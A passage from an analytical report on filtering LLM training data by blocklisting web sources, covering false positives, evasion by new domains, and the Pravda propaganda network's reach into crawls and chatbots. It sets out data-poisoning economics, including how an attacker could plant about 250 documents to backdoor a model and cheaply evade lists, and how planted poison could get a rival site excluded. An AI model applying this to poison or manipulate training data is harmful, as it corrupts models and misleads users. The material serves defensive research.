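A developer can turn any of this evidence into a blocklist, an allowlist or a score. The choice matters most for sites about which there is no evidence, which make up most of the web. A blocklist leaves these sites in the training data, while an allowlist excludes them. With a score, the developer has to choose a cutoff and a default for sites that have no score.

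The default score for unlisted sites can matter a lot. The Iffy index names only unreliable sites, so Lin and colleagues gave every site missing from it the top score of 1. The conspiracy site What Does It Mean, which the fact-checkers had rated 0, therefore got the same score as Reuters. Anyone who uses a blocklist also assumes that unlisted sites are reliable, usually without stating it.

An allowlist avoids that error but covers less of the web. Penedo and colleagues mention pseudo-crawling, in which people choose the permitted web addresses by hand, but they rejected manual curation for RefinedWeb because they needed trillions of tokens. With a score, the developer could keep a doubtful site but include fewer of its pages, or send its pages to a slower, more careful document-level detector.

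What each entry in a list covers, such as a whole domain or a single blog, matters as much as the type of list, especially on blogging platforms. For example, a platform at example.org might host 1,000 blogs of 50 pages each, including one attacker's blog that contains only poison.

| Entry on the blocklist | Poisoned pages removed | Harmless pages removed |
|---|---:|---:|
| The domain, example.org | 50 | 49,950 |
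| The attacker's host, mallory.example.org | 50 | 0 |
| The URL of one post | 1 | 0 |

The host entry seems best when the platform gives each blog its own host. If the addresses have the form example.org/mallory, all the blogs share one host, so the filter has to match the beginning of the URL instead. The attacker can also open another blog, often for free, and only the domain entry would cover that one.

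Lists and filters differ in whether they can single out a page within a domain. UT1, the Toulouse collection, keeps separate files of domains and URLs. Abadji and colleagues explain that this lets it cover both sites devoted to adult content and sites where some users post it. The pipeline by Gowtham and colleagues looks up only the registered domain, so it can't use an entry for a single page. A single quality rating would mean very little for blogspot.com, medium.com or wordpress.com, which Lin and colleagues removed from their analysis because they are not news sites.

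### What open pipelines exclude today

Developers who publish their methods mostly use source lists to target pornography, fraud and malware. OSCAR and RefinedWeb both do this, although OSCAR only labels the pages and lets the dataset's users decide whether to drop them. The main text on FLUX, Gowtham's pipeline, mentions only adult domains, but the appendix describes a filter that rejects domains in any UT1 category. Those categories include blogs and radio stations, so the two descriptions could produce quite different datasets.

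At least one open pipeline, the one for the German model in *From Data to Device*, excludes sites for falsehood by applying UT1's fake-news category. But the descriptions of OSCAR, RefinedWeb and FLUX mention no list compiled to block sites that tamper with training data. If such a site is missing from these datasets, it was probably excluded for something else that a school or mail server would object to.

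The lists also remove very little, perhaps even less than reported. Gowtham and colleagues report that the UT1 step in FLUX removed 12,057 documents containing 16.8 million tokens, which they give as 0.26% of all tokens. But the same table starts from 424.9 billion tokens, and 16.8 million is only 0.004% of that. The percentage for the language filter is based on that total, so the 0.26% is either a mistake or a share of some smaller amount. Based on the table's document counts, the UT1 step removed about one document in 20,000.

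A source filter that removes few documents can't lose much good text. The small number removed isn't evidence for or against the claim that the filter prevents poisoning, since an ideal list might also remove very few documents.

### The argument in four premises

Source exclusion has obvious attractions. It costs almost nothing to run, and it can remove text that looks perfectly normal, such as a fluent article with an invented statistic. It also lets a developer act on a pattern across a whole site, including patterns too weak to show on any one page. Whether it protects a model depends on four premises:

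1. Bad text is concentrated in sources that a developer can identify.
2. An attacker whose source is on the list cannot cheaply move to another.
3. The list is correct for the date of the crawled page.
4. The good text lost is small, and mistakes get corrected.

Premise 1 claims both that most bad text comes from disreputable sources and that the list includes those sources. The fraction of bad text that the list catches is the product of these two proportions. If 90% of bad text comes from disreputable sources and the list covers 90% of that, the filter catches 81%. This would substantially reduce the harm from content farms, which grows with their share of the data. But if an attacker had placed 5,000 poisoned documents, 950 would remain, nearly four times the 250 that sufficed in Souly's experiments. To leave fewer than 250, both proportions would have to be around 98%. So the premise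 could easily be true for low-integrity data and false for poisoned data.

Premise 2 holds only if replacing a listed source costs the attacker more than the attack is worth. Suppose each new source costs $10, the attack needs five that stay off the list, and the list catches 90% of new sources before the crawler visits. The attacker then needs 50 sources on average, which cost $500. If the list catches 99%, the cost is $5,000. If the new sources are free blogs, the attacker pays nothing at any catch rate and needs only the time and effort to open accounts. With an allowlist, a new domain starts outside the list, so the attacker has to get text onto a site that the developer already accepts.

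An ordinary misinformation site has more to lose by changing domains than a poisoner does. Carragher and colleagues describe how the founders of YourNewsWire, a site that fact-checkers had repeatedly criticized, moved it to newspunch.com in 2019. The founders blamed Facebook's fact-checking system for lost revenue, so the bad reputation had evidently hurt them, but they kept publishing. They also had readers to bring to the new domain. A poisoner needs no human readers and can abandon a domain as soon as a crawler has copied it.

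Premise 3 requires the developer to know when a source was bad. Suppose an intruder controlled the gardening site for three weeks in 2024 and Spamhaus delisted the site afterward. Applying a 2026 copy of the list to a 2024 snapshot would keep the intruder's pages, while applying a copy from those three weeks to every snapshot since 2013 would remove all the owner's articles. To avoid both errors, the developer needs entries with start and end dates, or an archived copy of the list for each snapshot. Old lists also go out of date, and Carragher and colleagues found that more than half the domains on unmaintained blocklists from 2017 to 2019 were dead.

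A reputation score based on links can go out of date because links change quickly. In the three monthly graphs that Kondrup and colleagues compared, 49% of all domains appeared every month, but only 19% of the links did. Some of this turnover must come from Common Crawl copying a different sample of pages each time. Even so, a score computed from one month's links may not suit another month's pages.

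Developers can measure one part of premise 4, but the other part depends on people. To measure the loss, a developer would have to examine a sample of the removed pages and count the good ones. The count should be broken down by subject and language, because a list could remove a tiny fraction of all good text and still take most of what exists on a medical subject or in a small language. Ratings for Brazilian news are scarce, which suggests that an allowlist would do this kind of damage there.

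An error gets corrected only if someone notices it, has a way to report it, and the developer acts before the next training run. The Chinese standard requires companies to accept complaints about intellectual property in their training data, but its clause on refusing sources gives a site's owner no way to appeal. Owners could check a public list such as UT1 for their domain, but if a developer keeps its list private, they can't find out whether their site is on it.

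## False positives: good text lost with a listed source

When Penedo and colleagues built RefinedWeb, they roughly checked how much good text their blocklist removed. The list combined ten UT1 categories, from gambling to file hosting, though 99% of its 4.6 million entries were adult sites. In a sample of 832 million pages, the list matched 6.04 million (0.73%). Some entries matched a single page and one matched 79,000. The developers then inspected every entry that matched more than 4,000 pages. They found fewer than 100 domains that didn't belong on the list, including pop-culture news sites and blogging platforms, but these accounted for a significant part of everything the list removed. The developers deleted them from their copy of the list.

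The paper doesn't give the exact number of wrong entries. If there were 50, they made up about 0.001% of the list. But 50 entries with more than 4,000 matches each cover at least 200,000 pages, or 3.3% of the pages removed, and probably a good deal more. The share of mistakes is some 3,000 times larger when counted in pages, because a list treats a blogging platform and an abandoned one-page site as one entry each. Knowing that a blocklist is 99.99% accurate therefore doesn't help much in judging its effect on a training set, unless the figure refers to pages or tokens.

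The audit was a sensible way to find mistakes that affected many pages, but it couldn't find smaller ones. It covered only entries that matched more than 4,000 pages each. The whole list matched 6.04 million pages, so at most 1,510 entries can have met that threshold, and nobody checked the other 99.9%. A wrongly listed gardening site with 60 pages would have stayed on the list.

The loss from filtering can also look smaller when measured by use than by the number of pages removed. *Octen-WebGR* (2026) describes a search system in which a language model answers a query by producing the address of a page. Its developers screened their table of about 200 million addresses against five UT1 categories and a list of malware URLs, and also removed addresses that contained an email address or a password. This removed 2.6% of the addresses, mostly because of the adult list, but those addresses were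 the right answer to only 1.2% of the searches in which a user wanted a particular site, less than half the share removed. Much of this loss was intended, so neither figure is a false positive rate.

### A filter that accepted the loss

Unlike RefinedWeb's developers, Okazaki, Hattori and colleagues (2024) accepted the loss of harmless sites in *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models*. They suspected that UT1 covered too few Japanese sites, so they added their own rules. Their filter dropped a host if it was on UT1 or if more than 0.1% of its pages contained the name of a dating site. It also dropped a host if more than 0.5% of its pages contained an expression from a handmade banned list, so six such pages were enough to remove a host with 1,000 pages.

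The team adjusted these thresholds by hand. In a footnote, they say they favored recall (catching as many bad sites as possible) over precision (catching only bad sites) to reduce harmful behavior in the trained models. They acknowledge that their blocklist contains "a lot of non-harmful websites" as a result.

| | Before the host filter | After | Lost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Pages | 185.8 million | 173.4 million | 6.7% |
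| Characters | 353.2 billion | 312.7 billion | 11.5% |

The pages that the filter removed averaged about 3,300 characters, against 1,800 for the pages it kept, which is why the loss is so much larger in characters than in pages. The filter also dropped Wikipedia, which the team planned to add from another copy, and the large forum 5ch, so part of the loss was neither a mistake nor a judgment about quality. The paper doesn't break the loss down by rule, so the harmless part could be anywhere from a small share to most of it.

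The loss is more troubling because Okazaki and colleagues applied the host filter after deduplication and their text filters, so all 12.4 million lost pages had already passed those checks. One of the text filters had removed pages with a high proportion of banned expressions. The finished corpus was still useful, since further training on it raised existing models' scores on Japanese benchmarks by 6.6 to 8.1 points. The team didn't train a model with the discarded hosts included, so nobody knows whether the scores would have been higher.

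### What firewall customers reported

Neither of these teams measured how often a list is wrong about small sites. The best evidence comes from computer security, where people complain when a firewall blocks a site they need. *Indicator of Benignity*, a paper by Liu, Sun and colleagues for the 2026 NDSS security symposium, examines six years of such complaints to a large security company. The company's detectors flag about 1.6 million new domains a day, and more than 65,000 organizations use the results in their firewalls.

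Between 2019 and 2024, customers reported 123,491 false positives. The company's researchers investigated each report and agreed with 121,073 of them, or 98%. That percentage measures how reliable the complaints were, not how often the detectors are wrong. At 1.6 million a day, the detectors would have flagged some 3.5 billion domains over the period, or about 29,000 for every accepted complaint.

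The true error rate must be higher than the reported one, because a customer had to try to reach the site, notice the block and report it. Only 23% of the reports arrived within 30 days of the detection, and half took more than 120 days. A training filter prompts few complaints, so its mistakes could last indefinitely.

Most of the accepted complaints were about domains that the company's malicious-website detectors had flagged. Many of these domains belonged to small businesses with weak security, and intruders had taken over some of them. The owner had often removed the malicious code by the time a customer complained, so the company counted the detection as a false positive even though it had been correct when made.

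The type of detector also mattered. General detectors, which look for signs of any kind of abuse, flagged about 5,000 domains a day and led to 8,154 accepted complaints over the six years. The detector for names that malware generates automatically flagged about 11 million a day and led to 1,114 accepted complaints. Liu and colleagues conclude that detectors aimed at specific threats are more accurate. That may be true, but this detector would draw few complaints in any case, because almost none of the generated names belong to a working site.

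One remedy is to exempt popular sites, which the company already did. The researchers merged several public rankings of popular sites to see how much further this could go, but the combined list covered at most 38% of the registered domains in the complaints. About half of those domains ranked below the top five million in Chrome's usage data, and a longer ranking would also exempt more malicious sites. The errors were scattered, with 97.7% of the hosts drawing only one complaint. The RefinedWeb method of inspecting the biggest entries would have missed nearly all of them.

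The accepted complaints covered 111,932 registered domains. If each had the average of 60 pages in Common Crawl's June 2026 snapshot, they would hold roughly 6.7 million pages, about 0.3% of the total. A developer who needs trillions of tokens could easily replace that volume. The variety might be harder to replace, because these sites belong to local firms and small organizations and are often the only place where their information appears.

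### Searching for evidence that a site is harmless

Liu and colleagues also built a program, IOBHunter, to find mistakes before customers do. It searches the web for pages that connect a flagged domain with a legitimate organization, and uses a language model to check whether each page does. It then looks for evidence that those pages can be trusted, and continues until it reaches a government website or runs out of results. For example, it might find that a clinic's main site links to the flagged booking page, and then that a state's register of licensed clinics links to the main site.

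On past complaints for which the web had some evidence, the program found trustworthy support for 68.4% of the harmless domains. Its precision was 99.2%, the share of domains it found support for that the company had cleared. But accepted complaints made up 99.0% of the test, so a program that found support for every domain would have scored almost as well.

In a more informative two-month trial in 2025, the company's systems flagged 15.1 million registered domains and hosts. The researchers set aside those that matched known malicious campaigns, which left 1.07 million to check. The search returned nothing useful for 98.5% of these.

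| Result of the trial | Hosts |
|---|---:|
| Search found usable pages | 16,033 |
| Program found trustworthy evidence | 6,571 |
| Confirmed false positives | 4,338 |
| Legitimate sites that intruders had taken over | 2,051 |
| Mistakes by the program | 182 |

The program ran without affecting the firewalls, and the company's researchers then corrected the 4,338 entries it found. Customers' complaints had led to fewer corrections, about 3,400 in an average two months. Checking against a ranking of the million most popular sites would have caught six of the 4,338 errors.

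A developer could run a similar check on the domains that a training blocklist removes. It would work best for businesses, schools and clinics, which appear in official records, and worst for the gardening site. The check would establish only who owns a site, and a real clinic's website can still contain a poisoned comment.

Blocklist makers don't always agree on which sites to list. *Is Protective DNS Blocking the Wild West?* (Plonka, Palacio and Perouli, 2025) compared UT1's malware category with two other free lists of dangerous domains, using a week of real lookups on a research and education network. Of the 1.79 million distinct names looked up, UT1's list matched 236 and the larger of the other two lists matched 2,907, but only 27 names matched both. The third list matched 27 names, none of which were on UT1's list.

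The lists have different aims, so some of this difference is legitimate. But the curator of one list kept blocking a frequently visited domain that the curator of another made sure not to block. Plonka and colleagues point out that the lists seldom give the reason for an entry, which makes it hard to decide who is right. A developer who wants to count false positives therefore has to define them first, and none of these curators uses "should not be in a training set" as the criterion for listing a site.

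### Collateral damage

Some good text is lost even when an entry is correct. Lewis and Sergeant, in their guide to running DNSBLs, discuss this as "collateral damage", a term they call emotionally loaded. They describe two causes. An operator may list more than the evidence covers, such as a whole range of IP addresses because a few of them sent spam. Or the source may be mixed, like a mail server that sends both spam and ordinary messages. Even a plainly infected machine can send legitimate mail.

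Lewis and Sergeant see nothing wrong with either practice if the operator discloses it, because a mail administrator may want an aggressive blocklist. That condition is harder to meet when a mail blocklist is used to filter training data, because the operator's disclosures describe only its effect on email.

With a mixed source, no decision about the whole source avoids both kinds of error. Keeping it admits the bad pages, and dropping it loses the good ones. If a fraction p of the pages are bad, then dropping the source costs

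(1 − p) / p

good pages for each bad page removed. A site just over China's 5% limit costs 19 good pages per bad one. A host just over the Japanese filter's 0.5% threshold for banned expressions costs about 199, if every page with such an expression is bad. For the forum with 250 poisoned documents among 100,000 pages, the cost would be 399 good pages for each poisoned one.

Excluding the forum could still be worthwhile, because its 99,750 good pages are only about 0.005% of a Common Crawl snapshot, and 250 poisoned documents can be enough for a backdoor. But a developer can't exclude every site that might contain a fraction of a percent of poison, because that would include almost every site where visitors can post.

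More good text is lost when a list names something that unrelated sites share, such as an IP address. Cloudflare, a company that delivers web pages for other sites, describes an Austrian court order that told internet providers to block 11 Cloudflare IP addresses in order to block 14 websites accused of copyright infringement. Thousands of other websites used the same addresses, and people in Austria couldn't reach them for two days. A training filter that took its entries from an IP-based DNSBL could exclude unrelated sites in the same way.

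Removing smaller units of text, such as lines instead of whole documents, loses less good text. Gowtham and colleagues compared versions of their FLUX pipeline by training small models on the resulting datasets. In one step, they stopped rejecting whole documents for containing a banned word and cleaned more individual lines instead. The dataset grew from 21.0 billion to 27.2 billion tokens, and the average benchmark score rose from 44.7 to 45.5. They made both filtering changes at once, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

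### Listings that someone causes on purpose

False positives can also be deliberate. Lewis and Sergeant report that some DNSBL operators have made "spite listings" of people who insulted them. They accept this practice if the operator openly states it as a criterion, but few developers would want to apply that criterion to their training data.

Outsiders can also get an innocent mail server listed. Many DNSBL operators detect spammers with decoys, such as unpublished email addresses that only someone sending mail blindly should reach. Li and colleagues showed that outsiders can discover some of these decoys and exploit them. The researchers tested this on their own harmless servers and got them onto the lists of 14 DNSBL providers. The fastest listing took three minutes, and all took no more than 24 hours. The servers stayed listed for seven to 30 days, until the entries expired automatically.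 The researchers warned all 14 providers, and five acknowledged the problem. One was willing to fix it, while others held back because of the cost.

A false listing can affect more than email. Li and colleagues found that four registries, which together manage 51 domain endings, delete domains that appear on DNSBLs. One of the 14 DNSBL providers was SURBL, which supplied UT1's phishing entries. A listing that someone caused on purpose could therefore, in principle, reach a training pipeline, and the developer would have no record of how it began.

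A developer might automatically list any site where a detector finds poison, since one poisoned page suggests that there may be others. This would give an attacker a second way to do harm. Someone who wanted to keep a rival's product reviews or a fact-checker's articles out of future models could post poison in a part of the site open to visitors and let the detector find it. On the forum, a single comment could remove 100,000 pages.

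A better detector wouldn't solve this problem, because the more reliably it recognizes planted text, the more reliably an attacker can use it to get a site excluded. Requiring several poisoned pages before listing a site would help against stray errors, but an attacker can usually post several times. The developer also can't tell from the text alone whether it was written by the site's owner or by someone with a grudge against the owner.

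The experiment by Li and colleagues was on mail lists, so its speed and success rate don't carry over to training filters. But the underlying weakness does, because the list responds automatically to evidence that an outsider can create. A developer can limit the damage by dropping only the poisoned page at first, and by having a person check who controls that part of the site before listing the whole domain. A poisoned comment under someone else's article isn't good evidence against the site's owner, but a poisoned article is if the owner writes everything on the site and no intruder put it there.

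### Whose text is lost

A small overall loss can still fall heavily on one subject or group of people. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025) measured the effect of leaving out sites whose owners have opted out of web crawling. These sites are not excluded to prevent poisoning, but the training data still loses whole sites of good text. General-purpose models performed equally well without these sites, but in specialized fields such as biomedical research, leaving out the major publishers made the models worse. If a reputation list wrongly included one large medical publisher, a test of general ability might not reveal the mistake.

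The loss can also differ by language. *Apertus* reports that when the developers of the Swiss model removed opted-out sites, English lost more tokens than the other languages did. The concern with UT1 for Japanese was that the list covered too few sites, so a developer who relied on it would have kept more bad Japanese text rather than lost more good text.

Lists of IP addresses put people in poorer countries at a disadvantage. Internet providers there often have few addresses and assign the same one to hundreds or thousands of customers. This sharing is especially common in Africa and parts of Asia. Giotsas and Fayed, in *One IP address, many users*, found that websites using Cloudflare's services limited traffic from shared addresses three times as often as traffic from other addresses. Yet bots made up, on average, only 7% of the traffic from shared addresses, compared with 13.1% from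 the others. This affects people who visit or post on websites more than it affects published pages, but it is a reason not to use a visitor's IP address to decide which forum posts to trust.

Penedo and colleagues, who developed RefinedWeb, filtered adult content by web address partly out of concern for minorities. They cited earlier research in which classifiers that read the text removed too much writing by or about minorities, and word lists removed legal and medical pages. Their argument depends on the assumption that a list of addresses treats people more evenly.

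Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, tested whether filters for harmful or low-quality text affect some groups more than others. They took five samples of about 100,000 English documents each from Common Crawl and identified the people named in them who have entries in Wikidata, a public database. They sorted these people by gender and by whether they were Western or "post-colonial", a category that broadly covers people from formerly colonized countries and ethnic minorities in Western ones. They applied seven filters and measured the share of mentions that each removed.

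| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Banned words, as in C4 | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Banned words, from Hatebase | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Toxicity classifier, Perspective | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| Toxicity classifier, fastText | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Toxicity classifier, profanity-check | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |
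| Quality classifier, trained on Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| Quality classifier, trained on OpenWebText | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

Each of the five filters for harmful text removed the largest share of mentions from a group of women, although the difference for Perspective is tiny. The two quality classifiers removed far more text and affected men more. Part of the loss among women came from the subject of the pages. Pornographic actors were the most frequently removed occupation among Western women, even though they weren't among the most frequently mentioned. The filters' developers presumably wanted some of those removals, so the unequal loss isn't a count of false positives.

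The seven filters Stranisci and Hardmeier tested all act on text. Their survey of 55 technical reports included blocklists of web addresses, with RefinedWeb's as the only example, but they didn't test one. Their results support the concern about text filters but don't show that source exclusion is fairer. RefinedWeb's blocklist may well have removed mentions of women at a higher rate too, since 99% of it consisted of adult sites. Researchers could test this by applying the UT1 blocklist to the same samples, because Common Crawl records the address of every page.

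## Evasion through new domains

Even a blocklist that removed no good text would fail if blocked publishers could post the same pages at a new address the next day. The second premise of the argument for source exclusion is that an attacker can't do this cheaply. Spammers have been trying to evade blocklists this way since 1997, and the Pravda network now provides a test of the premise on the web.

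### Why a bad record deters so little

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) uses game theory to study what happens when people can escape a bad reputation by changing their names. In its model, strangers meet in random pairs, and each chooses to cooperate or cheat. Each earns 1 point if both cooperate and nothing if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater earns 2 points and the victim loses 1. Players can look up everything done under a name, but anyone can take a new name for free between rounds.

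If names were permanent, players could deter cheating by refusing to cooperate with anyone who had cheated in the previous round. But when players can change names freely, a cheat can return as a stranger and earn 2 points every round. Players can discourage this by imposing "dues" on newcomers, who must cooperate even though veterans cheat them. A player who cheats and takes a new name gains 1 extra point, but then loses 1 point in the next round instead of earning 1, a difference of 2 points. Cheating is then worthwhile only for a player who will probably have left before the next round.

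Honest newcomers face the same distrust as malicious ones. Friedman and Resnick proved that in a large population where a few players are malicious or players sometimes make mistakes, no stable set of strategies produces much more cooperation than distrusting every newcomer. They also considered charging an entry fee for each name, which would let people trust newcomers but would also keep out people with little to gain from joining.

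A developer who relies on a blocklist trusts new domains by default. Imposing dues on new domains would have little effect on a poisoner who needs each one for only a single crawl. Domain registration fees serve as an entry fee, but a developer can't raise them.

Checking who owns a domain would help only if every registry did it. *How Sputnik Czechia's successor adapted to circumvent sanctions* (Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, 2026) describes 42TČen, a Czech site registered to a "Jiří Novák" who probably doesn't exist. The Czech registry blocked the site's .cz domain in August 2023 because the owner had supplied too little information. The site now uses a .com domain.

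### What a new domain is worth

Take an attacker who values a working backdoor at $100,000 and gives the attempt a 10% chance, which makes the attempt worth $10,000. Assume that a domain costs $10 and that a crawler copies 37 pages from it. That is how many pages Common Crawl held from the Pravda network's English site in November 2024, according to DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026). Seven domains would place 259 pages for $70, just over the 250 documents that sufficed in Souly's experiments. If a blocklist catches a fraction r of new domains in time, the attacker has to register 7/(1 − r) of them on average, and the cost in dollars is

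70 / (1 − r)

The attempt remains profitable until r reaches 99.3%. A harder behavior that needed 5,000 pages would take 136 surviving domains, and a list that caught 87% of new domains would make the attack unprofitable. Listing therefore deters attacks that need a lot of text better than those that need little.

The fee for a new domain is probably a minor obstacle compared with producing the pages and getting a crawler to copy them. The English Pravda site had been growing since 2023, but Common Crawl didn't copy large numbers of its pages until November 2024, by which time its crawler had probably come to rate the domain more highly. By November 2025 the archive held about 40,000 of the site's pages. If a crawler copies few pages from unknown sites, an attacker who changes domains has to establish the new one before the crawler will copy many of its pages.

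### Where the spammers went

The first public DNSBL listed known spam sources at fixed addresses. Lewis and Sergeant report that it had a major impact on those sources because so many administrators used it. Spammers responded by sending mail through other people's machines, using open relays (unsecured mail servers that pass on anyone's messages) and badly written scripts behind web contact forms. Other operators then started new lists to cover these tactics. Spammers also learned to spread a campaign over many addresses and domains so that each one sent too little to attract attention, a practice called snowshoe spam.

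An attacker whose domain is on one list may not need a new domain, because a developer may be using a different list. Metcalf and Spring's *Blacklist Ecosystem Analysis* compared 18 lists of malicious domains over 15 months in 2013 and 2014. Of the 30.8 million domains listed, 96% were on only one list. A single list supplied 24.1 million of the domains, so that percentage mostly reflects one provider. Still, of the domains on at least one of the other 17 lists, at most 18% were also on another list.

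Metcalf and Spring think that each list records a particular kind of abuse, detected in a particular way from a particular place on the internet. They advise defenders to use as many lists as practical, although this would also combine the lists' false positives. They call "whack-a-mole" inevitable, and think that sharing lists faster wouldn't stop attackers but would force them to set up new infrastructure for each attack. That is a real burden for someone who sends phishing emails every day, but it matters less to a poisoner, who may need to get past the filter only once.

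Some security companies publish lists of newly registered domains. Every new domain stays on the list for its first days or weeks, whatever its owner has done, and a mail server can delay messages from listed domains or filter them more strictly. This also affects honest new businesses, whose first invoices can end up in a spam folder. A spammer can get around the list by registering a domain early and waiting until it is no longer listed.

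### The domains of the Pravda network

The Pravda network's sites automatically repost and translate material from Russian state media and Telegram channels, and publish almost no original articles. Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, exposed the network in February 2024 and traced it to TigerWeb, an IT company in Crimea. *Russia’s so-called “Pravda” network expands worldwide* (2025), an investigation by DFRLab and the Finnish company CheckFirst, records the operators' later activity.

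| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| April 26, 2024 | Four new domains for the Baltic states and Moldova |
| July 28–30, 2024 | Two new domains for Georgia and Armenia |
| August 3, 2024 | 21 new domains for Ukrainian cities |
| Autumn 2024 | Older Pravda addresses begin redirecting to news-pravda.com |
| Early 2025 | 140 subdomains of news-pravda.com, for more than 83 countries and regions |

The 21 Ukrainian domains shared one IP address near Moscow, so a single blocklist entry for that address would have excluded them all. The six domains registered in April and July used Cloudflare addresses, which unrelated sites may share.

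By 2026 the network was publishing in more than 80 languages on more than 150 websites, according to DFRLab's *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026). Its yearly output is less certain. *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, a NewsGuard report (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025), gives 3.6 million articles for 2024 alone, but the journalist Aksyonova cites an analysis by CheckFirst and DFRLab that found a little over 3.7 million in total. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, as reported by the news site Pulse-Z, estimated about 6,000 articles a day in 2024, or 2.2 million for the year. The figure of 3.6 million is therefore probably too high for 2024. The network's output has since grown, and the same institute found up to 23,000 articles a day in May 2025.

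### How often chatbots repeat its claims

Sadeghi and Blachez tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the Pravda network had spread. They used three styles of prompt and collected 450 responses, Daly reports for the Ukrainian outlet United24 Media. The chatbots repeated the false story in 33.55% of the responses, debunked it in 48.22% and gave no answer in 18.22%, according to Techdirt's *Automated ‘Pravda’ Propaganda Network Retooled To Embed Pro-Russian Narratives*.

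Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found that chatbots repeated false claims much less often. They gave 13 prompts to four chatbots on April 22, 2025, running each prompt four times in Britain and four times in Switzerland, for a total of 416 answers. Of these, 21 (5%) supported a false claim, 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site, and four used a Pravda link to support a false claim.

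They criticize NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts or its scoring rules, for using obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters, and for counting some answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation. They attribute the citations of Pravda sites to "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published little. Chatbots cited those sites almost entirely in answers to narrow questions about details that mainstream media hadn't covered. If the network had influenced chatbots generally, its sites should have appeared in answers to broader questions too.

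That is good evidence against a general influence, but a data void doesn't rule out manipulation. A network that translates everything Russian state media publish will fill many data voids without targeting any of them. Alyukov and colleagues also acknowledge that their sample was small and narrow.

Two studies from late 2026 suggest that much of the disagreement comes from the choice of questions. *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026) describes a study that asked five leading models 6,000 questions, some drawn from Kremlin propaganda and some from ordinary news about Ukraine. The Global Disinformation Index, which studies disinformation websites, instead deliberately looked for data voids. Its study, *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), covers Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large.

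| Study | Subject of the questions | Answers | Share repeating or supporting the claims |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Sadeghi and Blachez | False stories from the network | 450 | 34% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | Broad and narrow Kremlin claims | 416 | 5% |
| Greene and Shapiro | Kremlin narratives and ordinary news | Nearly 90,000 | Under 10% |
| GDI | Claims with little mainstream coverage | 256 | 70% to 71% |

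GDI counted a claim as repeated even if the chatbot added a warning. Claude presented the claim as true in about 20% of all its answers, and Mistral in about 34%. These rates are still high, but they apply to questions that few people would ask.

### Live search and training data

These tests can't show that Pravda pages changed a model's weights, because a chatbot that cites a page has usually found it through a live web search (retrieval). A company can remove a site from that search immediately, without retraining the model.

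GDI tested an exclusion list of 191 sites on Claude. Listed sites turned up in the searches for 30 of 34 answers without the list, and for one with it. The number of answers that agreed with the false claim hardly changed (10 against 13), though GDI warns that the sample is too small to show a difference. But at least nine answers agreed with the claim when the search had returned no listed site. Excluding a source evidently doesn't keep a claim out of the answers if the model can find it elsewhere or has already learned it.

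There is less evidence about training data. The 40,000 English pages in Common Crawl were available to any developer who used the archive, but that doesn't show they passed anyone's filters. DFRLab tested Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, by giving it the opening of an article and checking whether it could continue the text word for word. The model's training data ended in December 2023, before most Pravda articles existed, so DFRLab used older propaganda.

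The model reproduced almost all of a January 2023 article by RT, the Russian state broadcaster, about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had copied that article at least 17 times. But the model couldn't reproduce anything from Reliable Russian News, another propaganda site, although Common Crawl had almost 10,000 copies of its pages. State propaganda can therefore reach a model's weights, but its presence in the crawl doesn't guarantee that it will. A model can learn a claim without memorizing the article, and this test wouldn't detect that.

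In *The Digital Poisoners*, Brandizzi searched Nvidia's filtered Nemotron dataset for 306 domains that he associated with the network. He found 21,998 documents from these domains in the high-quality part, or 30 per million, compared with only two per million in the low-quality part. He suggests that sophisticated filters have trouble recognizing subtle propaganda.

Brandizzi's search of Common Crawl probably included legitimate newspapers, which a quality filter would be right to keep. A third of the matching documents were in Slovak and another third in Ukrainian, and he classified only 2.68% as hardcore propaganda. Slovakia has a long-established daily newspaper called *Pravda*, and *Ukrainska Pravda* is a major Ukrainian news site. A developer who blocked every domain with "pravda" in its name would exclude legitimate newspapers too.

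### Would listing the domains work?

Blocking the main site's domain probably would have worked for more than a year. The operators had moved to news-pravda.com by the end of 2024, and the network was still publishing there in February 2026, despite public exposure and EU sanctions. If a filter matches registered domains, an entry for news-pravda.com covers all its subdomains. A developer who added that entry after DFRLab's report of February 2025 could have excluded most of the 40,000 English pages.

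Techdirt quotes NewsGuard as saying that the network keeps adding domains, which makes filtering "a whack-a-mole game for AI developers". That description fits the summer of 2024. The network later moved to one domain, which made it much easier to blocklist, and Common Crawl copied more of it that same autumn. An operator who wants a large presence in the archive may do better with one established domain than with many new ones, even though one domain is easier to exclude.

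Nobody knows how long the operators would keep their current domains if many developers blocked them. RT registered a mirror site, swentr.site, on March 6, 2022, within days of the EU's ban. DFRLab found in April 2026 that people across the EU could still open it. Moving cost RT very little, and the authorities left a well-known replacement unblocked for four years. A developer who updated its blocklist more often could do better.

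The Pravda network's text also exists outside the listed domains. As of March 2026, the network's five main sources were TASS, RIA Novosti, Lenta, Komsomolskaya Pravda and RT. Excluding the network but not those outlets would remove the translations and leave the originals. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found 1,907 Wikipedia links to 162 of the network's sites. Excluding those sites would remove the linked pages but not the Wikipedia sentences that rely on them. Deduplication compares wording, so it wouldn't help much with the translations either. In February 2026, twenty of the network's sites carried the same unsupported story, in several languages, about a call between the Ukrainian president and the Belgian prime minister.

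### Making new domains wait

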